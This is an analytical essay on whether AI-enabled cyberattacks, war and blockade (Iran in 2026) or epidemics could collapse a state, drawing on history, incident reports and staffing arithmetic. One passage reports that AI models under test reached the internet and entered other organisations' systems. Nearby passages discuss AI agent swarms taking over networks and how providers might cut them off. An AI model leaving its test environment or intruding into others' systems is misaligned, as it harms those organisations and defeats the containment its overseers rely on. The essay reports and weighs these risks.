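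Lawson, a communication scholar at the University of Utah, granted for the sake of argument that hackers could cause mass disruption, and asked whether collapse would follow. He assumed the first three of the five steps and disputed the last two.

Lawson's evidence came from bombing and from research on disasters. Air-power theorists between the wars had described industrial society much as the cyber-doom writers did, as so interdependent that one sharp blow would paralyse it. When New York stayed calm through several blackouts in the 1930s, the theorists replied that a deliberate attack would be different. But people also organised themselves after deliberate attacks. The day after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, staff from the city's twelve banks met in one surviving branch and began making payments. On 11 September 2001, nearly half a million people left Lower Manhattan in an evacuation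 that nobody had planned. Lawson concluded that cyberattacks were unlikely to cause collapse, since bombs and hurricanes had not.

He also thought the stories did harm. Fear of German bombers had helped keep Britain from confronting Hitler sooner, and he expected fear of hackers to encourage military control of networks, when societies would do better with decentralised systems and people free to improvise.

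Much of Lawson's argument holds up, but he claimed more than he needed to. He accepted the view that bombing hardened civilians' resolve, while the American survey of German morale found that bombing lowered it. His argument needs only the weaker claim that demoralised people did not overthrow their governments. The disasters he used as evidence were also local, and undamaged places nearby sent help. Franco points out that an AI-enabled attack could create crises in many regions at once, leaving less help for each.

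Lawson's evidence on panic needs a similar qualification. The sociologists he cites mean blind flight and the breakdown of social ties, which are rare, but buying too much is common. Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, reported that a run of technology failures this November set off panic buying. Stocking up is sensible for one household, but when millions do it, stock that would normally last longer runs out in a day or two.

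The 2011 version of *Beyond Cyber-Doom* said that the research did not support tales of infrastructure failure leading to social collapse. The later journal version called such tales unrealistic, a stronger claim that is harder to establish from cases that were mostly short.

### What a quiet record can prove

*Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe*, a 2020 commentary by James Andrew Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes a similar argument but covers the attackers in more detail. Like Lawson, Lewis relied on the bombing surveys and thought that economies were sturdier than they looked. He also gave reasons why no catastrophic cyberattack had occurred despite 25 years of warnings. Most groups lacked the skill and organisation to cause physical damage, and criminals saw little money in it. States that could do it were unsure whether the United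 States could identify them, and would not risk massive retaliation.

Two of Lewis's supporting claims now look weaker. He wrote that no one died in the North American blackout of 2003, but in 2012 Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated about 90 extra deaths in New York City alone. He also wrote that no one had ever died from a cyberattack. In June 2024 criminals disabled Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, and one hospital trust later found that a test result delayed by the attack had contributed to a patient's death.

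The more serious problem is that Lewis's explanation weakens his own forecast. If catastrophes have not happened because few people had the skill and those few feared retaliation, their absence is weak evidence about what a capable and undeterred attacker could do.

Even with unchanging attackers, 25 years is a short record. With a constant risk of 5 per cent a year, there would be more than a one in four chance of 25 years without a catastrophe (0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28). At 11 per cent a year, the chance would still be about one in twenty. The record makes a constant risk of a third a year almost impossible, since the chance would then be about one in 25,000. Anyone who now puts the risk that high has to believe something has changed. In June the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date within months,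 according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026).

Ukraine since 2022 is the best answer to the charge of selective evidence. Russia had skilled hackers, a strong motive and, because it was already at war, little reason to hold back. On the morning of the invasion, its hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems. That April they again tried to black out part of the grid, but Ukrainian defenders stopped them. In December 2023 they wiped thousands of servers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, which had about 24 million customers. Kyivstar restored its services within about eight days. Russia used missiles to do lasting damage to the power system.

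Unlike restraint, a shortage of labour might explain that record, since the hackers spent months inside Kyivstar to cause about a week of disruption. If preparation limited Russia, AI would help the next attacker a great deal. If Russia was limited instead because engineers can reinstall software and close switches by hand, AI would help much less, unless it also made machinery easier to wreck.

### What AI has changed so far

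The clearest change AI brings is in finding software flaws. Wilson reports that in August American researchers used OpenAI and Google models to find weaknesses that had gone unnoticed for more than a decade in PHP, a programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. Defenders can use the same tools, and the main AI companies have given trusted partners early access to their best models so they can find and fix flaws before attackers do.

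Attackers have also gained from the fixes, because publishing a fix draws attention to the flaw. Attar and Habib (2026), in *Current Efforts Aren’t Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus*, calculate that the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in an attack has fallen from a month to 11 days. Attacks using flaws that had no fix have roughly doubled since capable open models came out this summer. Anyone can download and run an open model, so its maker cannot cut off people who misuse it. If hackers need 11 days and a company takes a month to install updates, the company can no longer rely on the old rule that a weakness closes once somebody has used it.

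On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI, but added that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). On 1 December it announced a significant increase in capability. Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, a simulated network in which the institute had planted no flaw for them to find, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The statements are compatible because the first was about what criminals were doing that autumn and the second was about what the best models could do by the end of it. Criminals usually gain the same capabilities later.

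So far there is only modest evidence that AI has changed criminal hacking. Orange Cyberdefense, a French security company, told Wilson that it had tracked 7,500 extortion attacks in the nine months to September, compared with 7,100 in all of 2025, and that AI had run none of them automatically. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, said most hackers still trick people into giving up their passwords because that costs less than finding new flaws. Attar and Habib agree that attackers generally keep a person in charge, though they expect that to change soon.

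Agents have gone further in tests. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which its models had reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems. Franco adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all used the same contractor, which may have left the test environment connected to the internet by mistake. The shared contractor may therefore have given all three companies the same security weakness.

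Wilson reports that specialists see the biggest shift so far in operational technology. Attacks on industrial equipment used to require rare expertise and months of expensive planning. An AI agent with knowledge of the manuals for thousands of devices reduces the expertise and planning needed. It would still have to deal with the particular wiring of each plant and with safety devices that do not depend on software.

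### Freezers and a bad week in November

On the night of 11–12 October 2026, somebody switched refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets to defrost. *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (Martin, 2026) gave an early count of about 300 Intermarché and Netto shops and fewer than 100 Coopérative U shops. Prosecutors later counted around 700 victims. Intermarché's chief executive estimated the losses at tens of millions of euros in one day. The heat also caused fires, according to *AI Experts Already Doomsday Prepping* (Landymore, 2026).

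Three weeks later, on 2 November, a second wave hit supermarket freezers in nine countries, according to 24matins' *Cyberattaque des frigos, l'Europe découvre une faille très concrète* (2026). Retailers said the attackers had set freezers to 50°C. *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* (Martin, 2026) reported that the wave affected more than 50 shops in Belgium, over a dozen across Ireland, Estonia, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, and a few in Sweden.

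Nobody has established who carried out the two attacks, whether it was the same group, or whether AI helped. The effect on the food supply was small, because most shops kept their freezers running and the others still sold bread, tins and vegetables. The attacks are still worth taking seriously because many of the controllers were discontinued products that no longer received security updates, and no law obliged the manufacturers to fix them. One Belgian installer said the units needed physical changes as well as new software. Hackers had used the same maker's controllers against supermarkets in Russia and Israel in earlier years, which exposed the weakness, but nobody had fixed it.

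The outages of 11–17 November, described in the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), had more ordinary causes. Microsoft's email and office services failed around the world on the 11th. On the 13th a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights from taking off across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. A software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase on the 16th, and on the 17th Apple, the hotel chain Marriott and a classified network at the National Security Agency had trouble. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were connected or that hackers had caused them.

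Reports differ on how far rushed patching was to blame. Wilson writes that American officials blamed the hurry to update software for the Microsoft, aviation and NSA outages. The Associated Press links only the NSA outage to rushed patching, citing the director of national intelligence, who said that some systems had not come back up after staff patched PHP. Microsoft traced its failure to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer, and said AI had not caused the outage. Microsoft's account is more specific, so the safest conclusion is that patching caused one of these outages and may have contributed to others.

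The NSA's network disruption lasted three days. Intelligence work continued, according to two people familiar with the agency (Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*). The agency credited its layers of redundancy (Toropin and Tucker, 2026, *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down*). Still, the episode suggests that defenders take a risk when they move fast. A company that waits a month to update gives attackers time to strike, but one that updates overnight without testing risks crashing its own systems, as CrowdStrike's update crashed its customers'. AI will keep finding flaws in widely used software, so many organisations will have to make this choice in the same week.

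### What the forecasters expect

VandeHei and Allen (2026) spoke to more than 50 leaders in government, business, AI and security for *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, an Axios column unrelated to the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them expected constant, highly disruptive cyberattacks over the next 18 months. The best case they described was occasionally losing access to a bank or to air travel for a day. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, told Wilson that the threat is milder than the popular picture of it but more serious than most people think. These accounts mostly describe service disruption, and none of the experts predicted that a government would fall.

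The most quoted estimate comes from Attar and Habib of Bridgewater, a very large hedge fund that is managing its money on the basis of a one-in-three chance of an economically destabilising attack within a year. They do not say how large an attack would have to be to count, or how they arrived at a third. Investors can reasonably act on a gloomy figure if being caught out would cost them more than being too careful. Attar and Habib counted incidents from public disclosures, press coverage and company filings, and attributed a rising share to AI, but some of that rise must reflect journalists and companies looking harder for AI. Even so, the estimate comes from people who lose money if they are badly wrong, and an attack could destabilise an economy without coming close to collapsing the state.

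Sabin's interviews concerned Amodei's broader warning that a swarm might take over the whole internet. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify called that nearly impossible and very expensive, because the internet consists of many separate networks running different technology. Dhamani also asked what "take over" would mean. Reading somebody's email, using their computer to send spam and switching off their power station require very different degrees of control.

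Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, said the need for computing gives defenders a way to restrain a swarm of AI agents that they have never had with a botnet. An ordinary botnet runs almost free on the machines it hijacks, but a swarm has to run large models somewhere. If it uses a commercial model, the provider can notice and cut it off, and if it uses an open one, someone has to pay for the hardware.

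Swarms of AI agents may be easier to control than the malware they create. Researchers at the security start-up Calif used AI to help build a worm that could hijack accounts on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, and spread to each victim's contacts without anyone clicking on anything. Once written, such a worm can spread without an AI model. Agents could also steal computing power, though a data centre's owner would probably notice.

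Jack Nelson, head of security at the software company Ivanti, argued that a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous". Thousands of agents making adequate decisions very fast could cause a lot of disruption without touching most of the internet. This answers the objection that networks vary too much, since a country can be in trouble long before all its networks have fallen. It doesn't show that the later steps would succeed, because a swarm that makes many mistakes reveals itself, so defenders can start repairs sooner.

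### Signs that the pattern is breaking

Three measurements would show whether AI has ended the run of short, limited incidents: how many essential services a deliberate attack stops in the same country on the same day, how long it takes to restore them, and how quickly attackers regain access to repaired systems.

| Incident | Services affected | Time until most were back | Repeat attack |
|---|---|---|---|
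| Ukraine's grid, 2015 | Electricity | About 6 hours | Same unit, a year later |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Banks, ministries, shipping | Ten days at Maersk | None through the same update |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Fuel | 5 days to restart | None known |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | Airlines, hospitals, banks | Hours to 6 days | An accident |
| Supermarket freezers, 2026 | Food retail | Some units needed physical changes | Similar equipment, three weeks later |
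| November outages, 2026 | Email, flights, payments, an NSA network | Hours to 3 days | No known attacker |

The last two measurements together give the share of time a system is out. If it takes *T* days to restore and then works for *U* days before attackers break it again, that share is *T*/(*T* + *U*). This is the earlier model of damage and repair, expressed in quantities a company could record. If the system takes three days to restore and then works for a month, it is out about 9 per cent of the time. To keep it down half the time, attackers would have to break it again three days after each repair. Attackers who could double the month-long case's repair time and halve its working time would quadruple the ratio of *T* to *U*, raising the share from about 9 per cent to about 29 per cent.

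Restoration time matters most when an outage lasts longer than two to four days, because hospital generators then run short of fuel. The accidental CrowdStrike failure spread across many sectors within hours, but most affected organisations recovered before their reserves ran out. A deliberate attack on that scale, with attackers returning every few days, would be unprecedented. Several services failing in one week for unrelated reasons, as in November, would not count as such an attack.

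Re-entry is the hardest to measure, because companies seldom report that the same people have broken in twice. The freezers are a partial exception, because attackers returned to the same type of device in November. They did not necessarily return to the same shops, since that wave mainly hit countries other than France. From December 2027, EU law will require manufacturers to support products for about as long as customers can expect to use them. For freezer controllers that are already out of support, the rate of re-entry depends on how quickly shopkeepers replace them or take them off the internet.

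## Iran in 2026: bombing, a killed leader and a blockade together

Iran has been under several of these pressures at once in 2026. The United States and Israel bombed the country, killed its supreme leader and damaged its gas plants, and the US Navy then blockaded its ports. The attacks and blockade followed some of the deadliest protests in the Islamic Republic's history, when the government already looked weak. On 5 December the government was still giving orders and its forces were carrying them out.

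### From the protests to the second blockade

The protests began on 28 December 2025 over economic hardship and spread across the country. On 8 January, seven weeks before the bombing began, security forces fired on the crowds after Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last shah, called people into the streets. The government also cut nearly all internet access. Commanders had ordered their men to shoot fellow citizens, and enough of them obeyed to kill thousands of people. The government admitted to about 3,100 deaths, and outside estimates are several times higher.

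American and Israeli aircraft attacked Iran on 28 February. Israel struck the compound of Ali Khamenei, who had led the country for nearly 37 years, and killed him. President Trump told Iranians to take over their government once the bombing ended, and offered soldiers and police immunity if they laid down their weapons.

An interim council took charge the next day. On 8 March the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the supreme leader, elected Khamenei's son Mojtaba. The Revolutionary Guards, the force the clerics set up in 1979 to protect their new regime, reportedly forced a quick vote and pressured members, according to Just Security's *The Entrenchment of Iran's Security State* (2026). On 17 March Israel also killed Ali Larijani, the security chief, whom many by then considered the country's real leader.

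The government had again cut Iran off from the global internet when the war began. In many AI scenarios, an attacker takes down the network to paralyse the state. Iran's rulers did it themselves, twice in two months, because they expected it to hurt their opponents more than it hurt them. They could do this partly because Iran's domestic network keeps banks and local services connected when foreign links are closed, though an attacker would have no reason to spare that network.

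The two sides agreed a ceasefire on 8 April. Talks failed within days, and on 13 April the US Navy began stopping ships going to and from Iranian ports. Iran had been restricting traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil, so each side was blockading the other. On 17 June the two presidents signed a memorandum to end the war, and the blockade ended the next day. The new supreme leader endorsed direct talks but said they would not mean accepting the enemy's point of view, according to CNA's *US lifts blockade of Iran and Iranian supreme leader endorses direct talks* (2026).

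Fighting resumed on 8 July. Trump declared the ceasefire over but agreed to continue talks (Holland and Alashray, 2026, *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*). The blockade returned on 14 July, and American forces bombed Iran again around the start of September. Estimates of the war's death toll in Iran range from about 3,400 to 7,650.

### Gas, power and bread

In March Iran exported about 1.8 million barrels of crude oil a day. Under the second blockade its visible exports fell close to zero, according to The Levant Files' *Iran Rations Power, Bread and Medicine as the US Blockade Tightens* (2026), though it still sells some oil overland and across the Caspian Sea. Iran refines less petrol than it burns, and in late August drivers in Tehran were queuing for petrol from midnight.

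Repairs to Iran's gas system have been slow. The country generates 86 per cent of its electricity from natural gas. Early in the war, air strikes damaged four gas-processing plants and removed 230 million cubic metres a day of capacity. An official of the state gas company says crews have restored about 100 million of that. This amounts to 43 per cent in roughly nine months, or about 1.5 per cent of the outstanding damage each week. A single strike could keep a grid down for a year if repairs ran at 1 per cent a week. Iran's gas repairs have been nearly that slow, so such a rate is not absurd, at least for a country that cannot easily import parts.

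In earlier winters Iran was short of about 300 million cubic metres of gas a day, and the government warns that the gap could grow to 430 million this winter. The increase of 130 million equals the capacity that crews have not restored. The exact match must be partly luck, since winters differ and all the figures are round, but war damage is probably the main reason the shortage is worse. The shortage began before the damage, and Iranians were already living with daily blackouts of three or four hours in early 2025.

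The strikes also knocked out 4,200 megawatts of generating capacity, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran grapples with deepening energy crisis amid war deadlock*. A member of parliament says 600,000 people have lost their jobs in six months because of power shortages. Household power cuts are still short, though. Naharnet's *War-weary Iranians face cuts in electricity, heating gas and even bread* (2026) reports that Tehran loses power for two hours, three times a week, or less than 4 per cent of the time. In the worst weeks of last winter, some Ukrainians had power for only a couple of hours a day. Iran in 2026 is therefore a severe test of whether a state can survive a killed leader and a blockade, but only a mild test of losing electricity. Trump threatened in late March and early April to destroy the country's infrastructure, but the ceasefire came before he tried.

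Rising prices and medicine shortages are causing worse hardship. Food prices more than doubled in the year to late October. The dollar reached 3 million rials on 29 November, making the monthly minimum wage worth about 55 dollars. Pharmacists said in September that 90 essential drugs were in short supply, but the drug regulator later put the number below 40. Insulin costs up to six times what it did a year ago.

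In at least three provinces, officials have begun limiting how much subsidised bread a household can buy, and anyone who wants more pays 5.2 times the price. Bakers and customers received no warning, and a hardline newspaper accused the government of rationing in secret. Saddam Hussein's ration system provided nearly free food, which gave families a reason to stay on his lists. Iran's quota is unlikely to win the government support because it limits cheap bread that people could already buy.

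Officials are nervous about the anniversary of the January killings. A Revolutionary Guards spokesman said on 29 November that the enemy was plotting to use it to provoke unrest. Some truck drivers have threatened to strike over the price of tyres and engine oil, but protests over pay have so far been scattered and apolitical. On 5 December the foreign minister defended the crackdown and promised to repeat it if necessary, according to Iran International's *Iran FM defends January crackdown, vows to repeat it if necessary* (2026).

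### What planners expected and what analysts found

Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, had long dismissed the idea of starting an uprising in Iran. Its director, David Barnea, changed course after a twelve-day war in June 2025. He planned to kill Iran's leaders and bomb the country for several days, and expected the opposition to riot and the government to fall. On 11 February 2026, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told Trump at the White House that the Islamic Republic was ready to fall. The next day the director of the CIA called Netanyahu's outline "farcical".

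Gamblers on the betting site Polymarket were also divided. On the day the war began, 59 per cent backed the regime to survive the operation, but 55 per cent expected it to collapse by the end of 2027, according to Arab News' *How long can Iran’s regime fight on?* (2026). By early June, the share expecting collapse had dropped to 13 per cent.

A month into the war, the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *One Month In* (2026) found the Iranian state badly damaged but its core intact. Iran had quickly replaced its dead leaders, its forces were still firing missiles and drones, and there had been no large-scale defections from the security services. Netanyahu had by then conceded that "You can't do revolutions from the air". In July, Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) concluded that the state still had the cohesion and security forces it needed,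 and that the war might even have strengthened some of the institutions it was meant to weaken. *After 6 months of war, Iran's battered regime remains entrenched* (Al-Shalchi and Myre, 2026) reported that the government had taken a harder line.

Many of these writers thought the war was a mistake, so they had some reason to notice its failures. American intelligence agencies had less reason to, but in March they also judged that the regime was not at risk of collapse. At nine months, the state power company publishes a schedule of power cuts and carries it out, ministers raise the price of petrol, and the president meets trade unions to head off strikes. A government that had lost control of most of its territory could do little of this.

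### Why the state held

Iran has overlapping institutions, including a regular army and the Guards, elected officials and clerics who can overrule them, and a wide network of businesses and foundations that the Guards and clerics control. Vanda Felbab-Brown argued in Brookings' *After the strike* (2026), a collection of comments from the first days of the war, that weeks of killing newly appointed leaders would not make these forces and their assets disappear. In the same collection, Mara Karlin thought that local commanders were probably launching the first missiles on authority they already held. This arrangement can keep working while headquarters is temporarily out of action.

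The Guards also gained power as others lost it. A week into the war President Masoud Pezeshkian apologised to neighbouring states for Iranian attacks on them, and had to back down when the Guards and hardliners objected. Larijani's death removed one of the people best able to negotiate. Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute thinks the Guards' consolidation mattered more than the succession. In *Decapitation strikes unlikely to topple Iran’s regime* (2026) he calls them the one institution built for war, disruption and fear.

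Nobody inside the country was in a position to take over. Pahlavi, the best-known opposition figure, told his supporters to stay at home and wait for a final call. Security forces patrolled the streets and arrested people they accused of helping the enemy. The United States had secretly armed Iranian Kurdish groups before the war, and Israel bombed targets in the north-west to clear a path for them, but they never launched the offensive Israel hoped for. Trump accused the Kurds of hoarding the weapons, and their leaders denied it.

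The lack of street protests is harder to interpret than the absence of an armed rival. Some Iranians may have rallied to a country under attack, as Chatham House suggests. Others had watched people die in January and had no weapons, and people were also busy surviving the bombing. These explanations would look the same from outside, but only the rallying would be likely to last long after the bombing stopped.

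### The case that the regime is eroding

Al Majalla's *Iran's regime didn't fall, but it is being eroded* (2026) argues that regimes collapse through a long series of blows. It traces Saddam Hussein's fall in 2003 to the Gulf War of 1991, and Bashar al-Assad's fall in Syria in 2024 to 2011 or even 2005. Iran has lost its leader, many commanders, most of its air defences and much of its navy, so its hard line may be a symptom of weakness. *Survival Is Not Strength* (Mina, 2026) also warns against confusing a regime's survival with its legitimacy or influence.

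The historical argument is based only on regimes that fell, leaving out those that survived a heavy blow. American bombers flattened most of North Korea's cities in the early 1950s, and the same family still rules the country. Even in Al Majalla's examples, the regimes fell at least seven years after the first blow, and it took an invasion or armed rebels to bring them down. Iran may well be eroding in the same way, but that doesn't support a forecast of collapse within weeks.

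The erosion argument could prove right soonest on money. In October the American admiral in charge of the blockade said it had kept $25 billion worth of crude off the market and was disrupting the Guards' payments to allied militias abroad, though he has an interest in saying so. The argument would become much stronger if the Guards and police at home began to miss their wages, because they would have to shoot at the next crowd.

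Outsiders can also be badly wrong about what Iranians think. The government punishes dissent, and even people complaining about bread prices will not give reporters their names. In August 1978 the CIA judged that Iran was not in a revolutionary or even a pre-revolutionary situation, but the shah fled the following January.

On 28 February gamblers gave the regime a 41 per cent chance of falling. Even if they were right, it was more likely to survive than not, so this one case hardly refutes them. The regime's survival does count heavily against anyone who was sure that killing the leader would be enough to bring it down.

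### Killing or seizing a leader

The best statistical evidence on the effects of assassinating leaders comes from *Hit or Miss?* (2009), by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken. It covers 298 assassination attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. Whether a bullet hits or misses is largely luck, so Jones and Olken compared countries where the leader died with countries where he narrowly escaped. Autocracies whose leader died were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy. In democracies, the killing had no detectable effect on institutions.

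Killing an autocrat can therefore change a country, but it usually does not. If the country does move to democracy, the change may be quite orderly. Most of those assassins also acted alone or in small groups, while no air force was bombing the country. An attack from abroad might unite officials whom a domestic assassination would have divided.

Khamenei was 86, and Iran would have had to replace him soon anyway. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz found that the regime survived in 92 per cent of the 79 cases in which a dictator died in office between 1946 and 2014. The people around a dictator usually have more to lose from a fight than from an unsatisfactory successor. The bombing may have given Iran's elite another reason to choose a successor within eight days.

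Saddam Hussein's government collapsed in 2003 even though American strikes failed to kill him. American forces opened the invasion by bombing a farm near Baghdad where they believed he was staying, and in April they flattened a building in the city for the same reason, but he was at neither. Human Rights Watch examined the 50 strikes that the United States acknowledged against Iraqi leaders in that war and found that all of them had failed to kill their targets. The government fell within three weeks because American troops reached Baghdad and most of Saddam's soldiers went home, while he avoided capture until December.

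In Venezuela, by contrast, American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas on 3 January 2026 and flew him to New York to face criminal charges. Parts of the city lost power during the raid, and Trump hinted that American technical expertise had turned off the lights. Vice-President Delcy Rodríguez took over, the army recognised her, and she began cooperating with Washington on oil. Felbab-Brown estimated that 99 per cent of Maduro's regime stayed in power. If hackers did cause the blackout, they helped soldiers remove Maduro, but the state kept working under his deputy.

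Some American officials hoped to repeat this in Iran, but the United States needed somebody who would make a deal and whom the Guards would obey. Trump said the early strikes had killed several of the people he had in mind. He later claimed that regime change had happened, because the first regime was dead, the second was mostly dead and he was now dealing with a third. His three regimes were three groups of leaders, and the Guards, the police and the ministries under them had stayed in place throughout.

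## Epidemics and mass death

Iran's government lost its leaders in 2026 but kept the guards, clerks and engineers who worked under them. An epidemic can kill or sicken these people too. It infects the crews who run power stations and bakeries and the soldiers who guard them, but leaves the buildings and equipment intact.

Disease also spreads without follow-up attacks. The Allies had to bomb the Leuna oil plant 22 times to keep it shut, whereas a contagious disease keeps spreading after a single release or, far more often, after no attack. Outside help may also be unavailable. Hamburg, Louisiana and Puerto Rico all got help from places that had escaped the damage, but in a pandemic the neighbours may be sick too or may have closed the border.

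An epidemic could also make a government lose control without anyone disobeying it. Respiratory infections spread quickly among soldiers in barracks, and loyal police can't carry out orders if they are too sick to work. But most patients in past pandemics recovered within weeks and returned to work, often with some immunity, while a bombed transformer stays out of service until someone repairs or replaces it.

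### From infection to a lost service

People miss work in a pandemic because they are ill, in quarantine, looking after someone or afraid of infection (Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, 2025, *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics*). Canada's public health agency once predicted that 15 to 27 per cent of workers would be absent at the peak of an influenza pandemic, according to the article *Pandemic influenza*. *Behavioural responses to influenza pandemics* cites a British estimate that attendance among health workers might fall by 45 per cent at the peak, because many of them would also have children at home from closed schools.

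Researchers have measured fear mainly by asking people what they would do. In *The analysis of factors affecting municipal employees’ willingness to report to work*, about 11 per cent of municipal workers said they would not, or would rather not, come in during an influenza pandemic even if their employer required it, and 20 per cent said so if the employer only asked. The figures for hospital staff were higher, at 18 and 28 per cent, in *Characterizing hospital workers' willingness to report to duty in an influenza pandemic*.

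Suppose a power company's control room needs ten operators at all hours, or 1,680 hours of work a week. Its 40 qualified operators can cover that by working 42 hours each. If a share *s* of them is ill, dead or caring for someone, and a share *f* of the others stays at home out of fear, the share at work is (1 − *s*)(1 − *f*).

| Situation | Ill or caring (*s*) | Afraid (*f*) | Operators at work | Weekly hours each |
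|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% | 0% | 40 | 42 |
| Influenza pandemic, staff required to come | 20% | 11% | 28 | 60 |
| Influenza pandemic, staff only asked | 20% | 20% | 26 | 65 |
| Much deadlier disease | 30% | 50% | 14 | 120 |

The company could get through an influenza peak on overtime. In the last row, overtime would not be enough. The company would have to run the room with six operators at a time, and they would still work 72 hours a week. If fear kept no one at home, 28 people would turn up even in that case. The values of *f* for influenza come from the municipal survey, and the 20, 30 and 50 per cent are my assumptions. White, Schlegelmilch and colleagues (2020), in *Current Data Gaps in Modeling Essential Worker Absenteeism Due to COVID-19*, found too little data on recovery times and on absence caused by sick relatives to avoid such assumptions.

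Quarantine can remove control-room staff faster than illness does. Mulhall and colleagues report that one infected operator means quarantine for the whole shift, so an unprepared company could run out of control-room staff in a few weeks. With four crews of ten and a two-week quarantine, one infection in each crew within a fortnight would put all 40 operators in quarantine, although 36 of them were healthy. A company would presumably drop the rule and accept more infections rather than cut off power.

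Even a badly understaffed grid does not fail at once, because the equipment still works. Demand may also drop. *Electric Power Grids Under High-Absenteeism Pandemics* (Wormuth, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that Ontario used about 10 per cent less electricity during its strictest COVID-19 lockdown. The paper identifies staff absence as the main stress that a pandemic puts on a utility, and warns that the deaths of experienced staff would take away knowledge that is very expensive to replace. But it also reports that SARS, the 2009 influenza, Ebola and Zika had no widespread effect on power grids.

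Repairs are more vulnerable. On the hypothetical grid where an attacker disabled 10 per cent a week and crews repaired 20 per cent, a third of capacity was eventually out of service. If only 35 per cent of the crews were at work, as in the last row of the table, the repair rate would fall to about 7 per cent and the share out of service would rise to 59 per cent. A pandemic could therefore make a cyberattack or a bombing campaign much more damaging than it would be alone.

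The failures can also spread the disease. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, describes a loop in which sick and frightened workers stay away, services fail, and the government becomes less able to respond to the outbreak. People without running water can't wash their hands or easily stay at home, so more of them, including water engineers, catch the disease.

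COVID-19 was a mild test of this loop. A third of American water utilities were short of staff, and meat processing fell by as much as 40 per cent, but managers kept nearly everything running. The disease killed a small share of those it infected, so it is weak evidence of how many workers would come in during an epidemic that killed a third of those infected.

### States that lost many of their people

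The Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351, and perhaps nearly half of England's. England's parliament did not meet as planned in 1349, and the main royal courts closed for a term. But that June the king's council ordered workers to accept their old wages, and over the next decade royal judges punished thousands for asking for more. Alfonso XI of Castile died of plague in 1350 while besieging Gibraltar, and his son succeeded him. Siena's ruling council fell, but not until 1355, seven years after the plague, and a visiting emperor had encouraged the revolt.

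Egypt's Mamluk sultanate survived the Black Death and lasted until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517, but the historian Stuart Borsch argues in *The Black Death in Egypt and England* (2005) that too few villagers remained to maintain the irrigation canals, and that farming shrank for generations. Egypt is a better guide to a modern country than England because it depended on a large shared system that needed many workers, while survivors in England could farm the best of the land that the dead had left.

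Medieval states had an advantage over modern ones. Most people grew food, so the plague reduced the number of farmers and the number of people to feed in similar proportions, and a village could carry on without outside specialists. But fourteenth-century officials did not know how plague spread and could not make a vaccine.

The influenza of 1918–19 killed between 20 and 100 million people, or roughly 1 to 6 per cent of humanity. In *Impact of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic in Coastal Kenya*, Andayi, Chaves and Widdowson (2019) used colonial records to study five districts, where about 25 people in every thousand died. A doctor in one district estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of its residents fell ill, and in four of the five, sickness among officials slowed government work or closed offices. Food ran short across the area. Yet officials kept counting the dead and issuing medical advice, and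 in June 1919 officials in Nairobi asked the province for summary figures. The records are bound to overstate somewhat how well the administration coped, because offices without staff produced no letters.

Western Samoa had a far higher death rate. A ship brought the influenza there in November 1918, and about 22 per cent of the population died within two months. New Zealand, which had occupied the islands during the war, kept control, but anger at its handling of the epidemic later fed an independence movement. Nearby American Samoa kept ships and visitors out and had no influenza deaths.

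No government fell mainly because of the 1918 influenza. The German and Austro-Hungarian monarchies collapsed during its deadliest wave, but they were losing a war, and the disease was also killing people in the countries that beat them.

Liberia in 2014 is the best test of how a weak state withstands an epidemic. Its civil war had ended only eleven years earlier, and UN peacekeepers were still there. Ebola killed about 4,800 Liberians, roughly 0.1 per cent of the population, but by one estimate it killed 8 per cent of the country's doctors, nurses and midwives. Mulhall and colleagues cite a fall in rice yields of 12 per cent nationally and up to 25 per cent in the worst-hit districts, largely because people were afraid of infection.

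In August 2014 a crowd looted an isolation centre in West Point, a densely populated district of Liberia's capital, and patients fled. Soldiers and police sealed off the district and fired on protesters, and a teenage boy died. The government lifted the quarantine after ten days. In September the defence minister told the UN Security Council that Ebola threatened Liberia's national existence. But the army kept obeying orders, and the country held its delayed Senate elections that December. Foreign doctors, money and several thousand foreign soldiers helped, but they came from countries with hardly any Ebola, and such help might not come in a global pandemic.

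### Mexico and Peru

The strongest evidence that an epidemic can help destroy a state comes from the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires. Both epidemics coincided with political division and an invader who found local allies.

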